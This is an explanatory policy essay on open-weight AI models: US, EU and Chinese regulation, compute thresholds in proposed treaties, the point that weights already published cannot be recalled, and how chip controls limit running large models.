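American policy favors open weights. In a 2024 report, the Commerce Department saw no need to restrict them for now (Fortune, 2024), and President Trump's 2025 AI plan encouraged companies to release more (WorldECR, 2025). In the summer of 2026, officials considered sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. They backed off after an outcry from Silicon Valley, The Decoder reports. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI signed a letter against "premature restrictions", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. Nvidia, at least, has a commercial interest in open models, since people who run their own need chips.

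The White House's voluntary testing framework leaves out open models, although officials might review one later if it made a leap in capability, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) notes that the framework depends on developers' cooperation and was never suited to Chinese models such as Kimi K3.

The EU AI Act exempts open models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both stayed below the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only after using more than a third of the original training compute. The gain from R1 to V3.2 took far less than that. The Commission can order a model off the market, but this power doesn't reach copies that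 people have already downloaded.

China's government supports open models, and its AI Plus plan of August 2025 called for more open-source development. China's rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in China, so they don't restrict a foreigner who downloads the weights. An analyst told Fortune (2026) that cheap open models help China present itself as a responsible provider of public goods. Beijing would lose some of that influence if it accepted a limit on publication. But it could enforce one more easily than Washington, because most of the leading publishers of open models are Chinese companies.

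### The floor under a treaty

A treaty that stops new open-weight releases can't recall the models already published. Scher and colleagues propose banning training above 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (about 5 × 10^24) both exceeded that limit, and their weights have been public since 2025. Governments could reduce the use of these models by making websites remove them and punishing people who use them, but a saved copy will work just as well in twenty years. A treaty therefore can't hold AI capability below that of the best model published before it took effect, plus whatever improvements people can make to it.

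This floor is rising quickly. If a treaty takes a year or two to come into force, as MIRI expects, and open models stay three to eight months behind, open models will probably match today's best closed models by then. If governments wait for a frightening closed model before they start negotiating, an equally capable open one may be in circulation before they finish. An early agreement to stop publishing the most capable models during the talks would help, even if the two sides had settled nothing else.

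Controls on chips would still limit how people use the published models. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro is 2.8 terabytes, and just holding it in memory would take 35 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. That is more than twice the largest cluster Scher and colleagues would leave undeclared. Chip controls would not stop people from running smaller models, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched the frontier within a year. If that continues until a treaty begins, home computers will be able to run models only about a year behind the frontier of that date.
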